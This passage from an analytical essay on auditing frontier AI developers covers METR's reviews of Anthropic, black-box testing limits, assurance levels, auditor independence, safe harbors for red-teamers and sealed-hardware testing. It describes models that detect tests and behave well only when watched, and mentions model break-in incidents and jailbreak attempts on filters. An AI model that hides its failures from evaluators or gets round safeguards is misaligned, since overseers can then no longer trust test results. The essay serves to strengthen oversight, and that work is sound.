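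No bounty hunter could have found the fourth incident, because the evidence existed only in Anthropic's files. Anthropic's own staff found it, rather than METR, and they did so because an auditor was about to read the files. This suggests that the prospect of an audit can lead a developer to find problems before the auditor reads anything.

Judging a developer's explanation of an incident can also require transcripts. A critic whose complaints are reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later walked the letter back. Outsiders knew that the break-ins had happened, but to judge that explanation they would have had to read what the models wrote during them.

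Finally, the model may become unavailable before anyone can repeat a test. On 23 September, METR recorded its observations of an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2, based on API access and some information from Anthropic. METR (2026) published them on 9 November, almost seven weeks later, by which time it was already directing readers to a fuller assessment. A bounty hunter who disputed the September result would have needed access to that snapshot rather than the product customers received.

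Testing before release can also be narrow. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days, half the time the European Union's code of practice calls for in most cases, and used five tasks. It did not try to verify compliance with Anthropic's own thresholds or judge the model's alignment. Anthropic could edit the summaries for both models before METR signed off on them.

### Why queries alone are not enough

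Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues make the general case against relying on black-box access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). A tester who can only send inputs sees a tiny sample of what a model might do and has little basis for predicting the rest. A tester with the weights can calculate, rather than guess, which small changes to an input push the model towards a failure. Fine-tuning can bring back abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed. Examining the model's internal activity can reveal why it fails, which helps predict where it will fail next.

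Casper and colleagues also ask for "outside-the-box" access, which includes training data, documentation and the results of internal tests. METR needed this kind of access to reach its finding about monitoring, and even full access to the model itself would not have replaced it.

The argument is stronger now that some models can recognise tests. Suppose a model spots 90% of tests and always behaves well when it does, but breaks a rule in 1% of the conversations it takes to be real. A tester will measure a failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the rate that users experience. Running more tests of the same kind will make that estimate more precise, but no closer to the rate users experience.

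The newsletter *AI Radar #28* reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and AVERI, which promotes AI auditing, argue that some evaluators should therefore be able to read the raw chain of thought, fine-tune the model and use versions with reduced safeguards. They also want evaluators to have a control for adjusting how readily the model suspects a test. In the example, a tester who could switch off that suspicion would measure the full 1%.

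Casper and colleagues' argument applies when testers find nothing and the developer wants to treat that as evidence of safety. If a tester does refute the developer's claim, the refutation is valid no matter how little of the system the tester could see.

### Four levels of assurance

As Brundage and colleagues defined it in January 2026, a frontier AI audit is a rigorous check by outsiders who get extensive access to a developer's confidential information under secure conditions. The auditors test whether what the developer says about safety and security is true, and whether its models and working methods meet the standards that apply to them. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The last column of the table applies these levels to the kinds of claims discussed here.

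| Level | How the audit works | Status | What it could verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice; recommended as a baseline | That a named model gets the published score with the published settings |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of risks across the company | Recommended soon for the leading developers | That the company monitors its internal models as it describes |
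| AAL-3 | The auditor takes fewer assumptions for granted and examines more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible | That the records the company handed over are a fair account of what happened |
| AAL-4 | The auditor can rule out deception that would materially change the findings | Not yet feasible | That no concealed model or training run contradicts the claim |

In its October review, METR took Anthropic's account of its own records as given, so the review was nearer to AAL-1 than AAL-2, even though it looked beyond any single model. The third level is difficult because an auditor must allow for a company that is hiding records. Anthropic overlooked some transcripts even though it was trying to find every relevant record and disclosed what it found, and finding records that a company is hiding would be much harder.

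Brundage and colleagues want each audit to state the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. Under that rule, METR's agreement in October would lapse as soon as Anthropic had a model with substantially stronger covert capabilities. Brundage and colleagues also propose a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the US body that oversees public companies' accountants.

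The proposal has more than 40 co-authors, including several from METR and Apollo Research, which would probably get some of the auditing work. That is a reason to want people outside the auditing business to help set the standards, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### How independent an admitted auditor can be

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company would show it to evaluators and let them publish reasoned conclusions. It also names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace.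 According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's conclusions under the new terms but can still require redactions.

The first major result appeared on 5 November. METR spent about eleven weeks, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It held around fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. That is roughly 1,100 hours of work, less than a third of the 3,700 hours participants spent on Anthropic's jailbreak demo in February 2025. At $100 an hour, it would cost $110,000, twice the demo's total payout.

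Anthropic acknowledged in the public version of its August report that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it thought a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

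Even a challenger who had the private report could not have won a reward for refuting the public sentence, because 1.97 is less than 2. METR could point out that the sentence gave readers the wrong impression. It also reviewed the report's section on automated research again. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

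Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind the November assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other developers go faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether findings depended on them. It also listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Brinsa quotes METR's view that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

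Anthropic removed nothing from METR's October review, even though it had a veto. In November it had less power but removed a great deal, probably because METR had seen far more. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of an auditor's independence, because a company has less to remove when the auditor has seen little.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and because Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to decline the work under the rules for financial auditors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators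 to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a bank can't ask its supervisors to leave.

The objection about revocable access seems to me to be the strongest of these on the published record.

An auditor who expects to lose access after a harsh report has a reason to soften it, even if nobody makes the threat. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, apart from free use of its models. This removes the pressure that comes with being paid, but not the pressure to keep access. Outsiders cannot easily step in either. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not done so, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase.

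Some of these problems can be fixed. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient reviewer, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want auditors' pay to depend less on the company under review. An industry-wide fund that assigned auditors to developers would do this, and would make it harder for a developer to dismiss a critic.

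### Testing without an invitation

Bounty hunters need a developer's goodwill to keep their accounts, even though their conclusions don't depend on it. Terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards, and many safety tests consist of such attempts. A developer can close the account of anyone who tries, and a tester may also worry about claims under anti-hacking or copyright law. Midjourney, for example, banned the artist Reid Southen, who had been testing whether its image generator reproduced frames from films.

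The risk of a ban makes a search less worthwhile. A freelance programmer who would lose $20,000 of work without an account, and who puts the chance of a ban at 5%, faces an expected loss of $1,000, not counting the time spent searching. That is more than most of the rewards in OpenAI's public safety bounty.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed that developers make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbor, is not to sue people who do good-faith safety research and follow established rules for disclosing flaws. The second, a technical safe harbor, is not to suspend those people's accounts. To keep attackers from posing as researchers, a trusted third party such as a university could vet applicants, or an independent reviewer could hear appeals against suspensions.

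When the proposal appeared, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta already offered some legal protection through their security bounties, but Anthropic and Meta reserved the right to decide alone whether a tester had acted in good faith. Later that year the US Copyright Office declined to create an exemption for AI safety research, partly because it thought the obstacle was company policies rather than the copyright rule in question. HackerOne published a standard safe harbor for AI research in January 2026, but it protects testers only where a company has adopted it.

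A bounty usually protects testers only for work within its scope. OpenAI's public programme excludes jailbreaks, so a tester can't assume that its promises of protection cover them. If an independent organiser offered a prize for refuting a developer's claim, participants would therefore be taking a risk that the prize might not compensate them for.

### Running a secret test on a secret model

Developers don't want to hand over their weights, and an outsider with a good test doesn't want to hand over the questions, since the developer could train on them. Computer scientists have a partial solution in the trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. A test could run like this:

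1. The developer and the tester agree on a program that runs the model on the questions and outputs only a score. Both can read the program.
2. The developer publishes a hash of the weights and the tester publishes a hash of the questions, so that neither can swap them later.
3. The hardware loads the program and signs an attestation, a statement of exactly which code is running.
4. Each side checks the attestation and then sends its encrypted material, which only the sealed area can decrypt.
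5. The program runs, outputs the score with a signature, and erases the rest.

Limiting the output protects both sides. A score out of 500 can carry at most about 9 bits of information, so even a malicious program could not leak a meaningful part of the weights. Publishing the result for every question would release up to 500 bits, which is still tiny compared with the weights but could reveal a good deal about a secret test.

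Working versions exist on a small scale. Around the end of 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, ran a pilot with Anthropic and AISI that used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Claude. *Attestable Audits* (2025), by Christoph Schnabl and colleagues, describes a prototype that ran standard benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1. Zero-knowledge proofs, which use mathematics instead of special hardware to show that a calculation was done correctly, could do a similar job but are far too slow for the largest models.

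The hardware can also be compromised. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which inexpensive equipment attached to a computer's memory could extract secret keys from trusted execution environments and forge attestations. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a developer has if the test runs in its own data centre, so a neutral host would be safer.

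A signed score could settle a bounty without anyone having to trust the developer's arithmetic. Suppose a developer claims that its filter lets through no more than 5% of a defined kind of harmful request. The challenger and the developer agree on a program that generates such requests, and the sealed environment draws 500 at random, so the challenger can't submit only the ones that worked in practice runs. If the claim is true, about 25 or fewer should get through. If the bounty is paid only when 38 or more get through, the chance of paying it when the claim is true is less than 1%.

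The same signature could settle a replication market, with the test program's hash published before trading opens so that nobody can change the test to suit the bets. In both cases the system must record every run that anyone starts, because otherwise a developer could abandon runs that were going badly. If scores vary by about 2 points from run to run, reporting the best of ten runs would overstate the score by about 3 points on average.

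Nobody appears to have settled an AI bounty or a replication market this way yet. The attestation proves only that the agreed program produced the score, so an adjudicator would still have to decide whether the requests were harmful and whether the filter had failed. The developer would also have to show that the weights it supplied belong to the model it sells, for example by serving customers from hardware that attests to the same hash.

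Sealed analysis could in principle also cover confidential records. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise or analyse information too sensitive to share directly, and a program could count the serious incidents in a company's transcripts without showing anyone the transcripts. But it could count only the incidents in the transcripts it received. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident because the transcripts containing it were not in the set searched.
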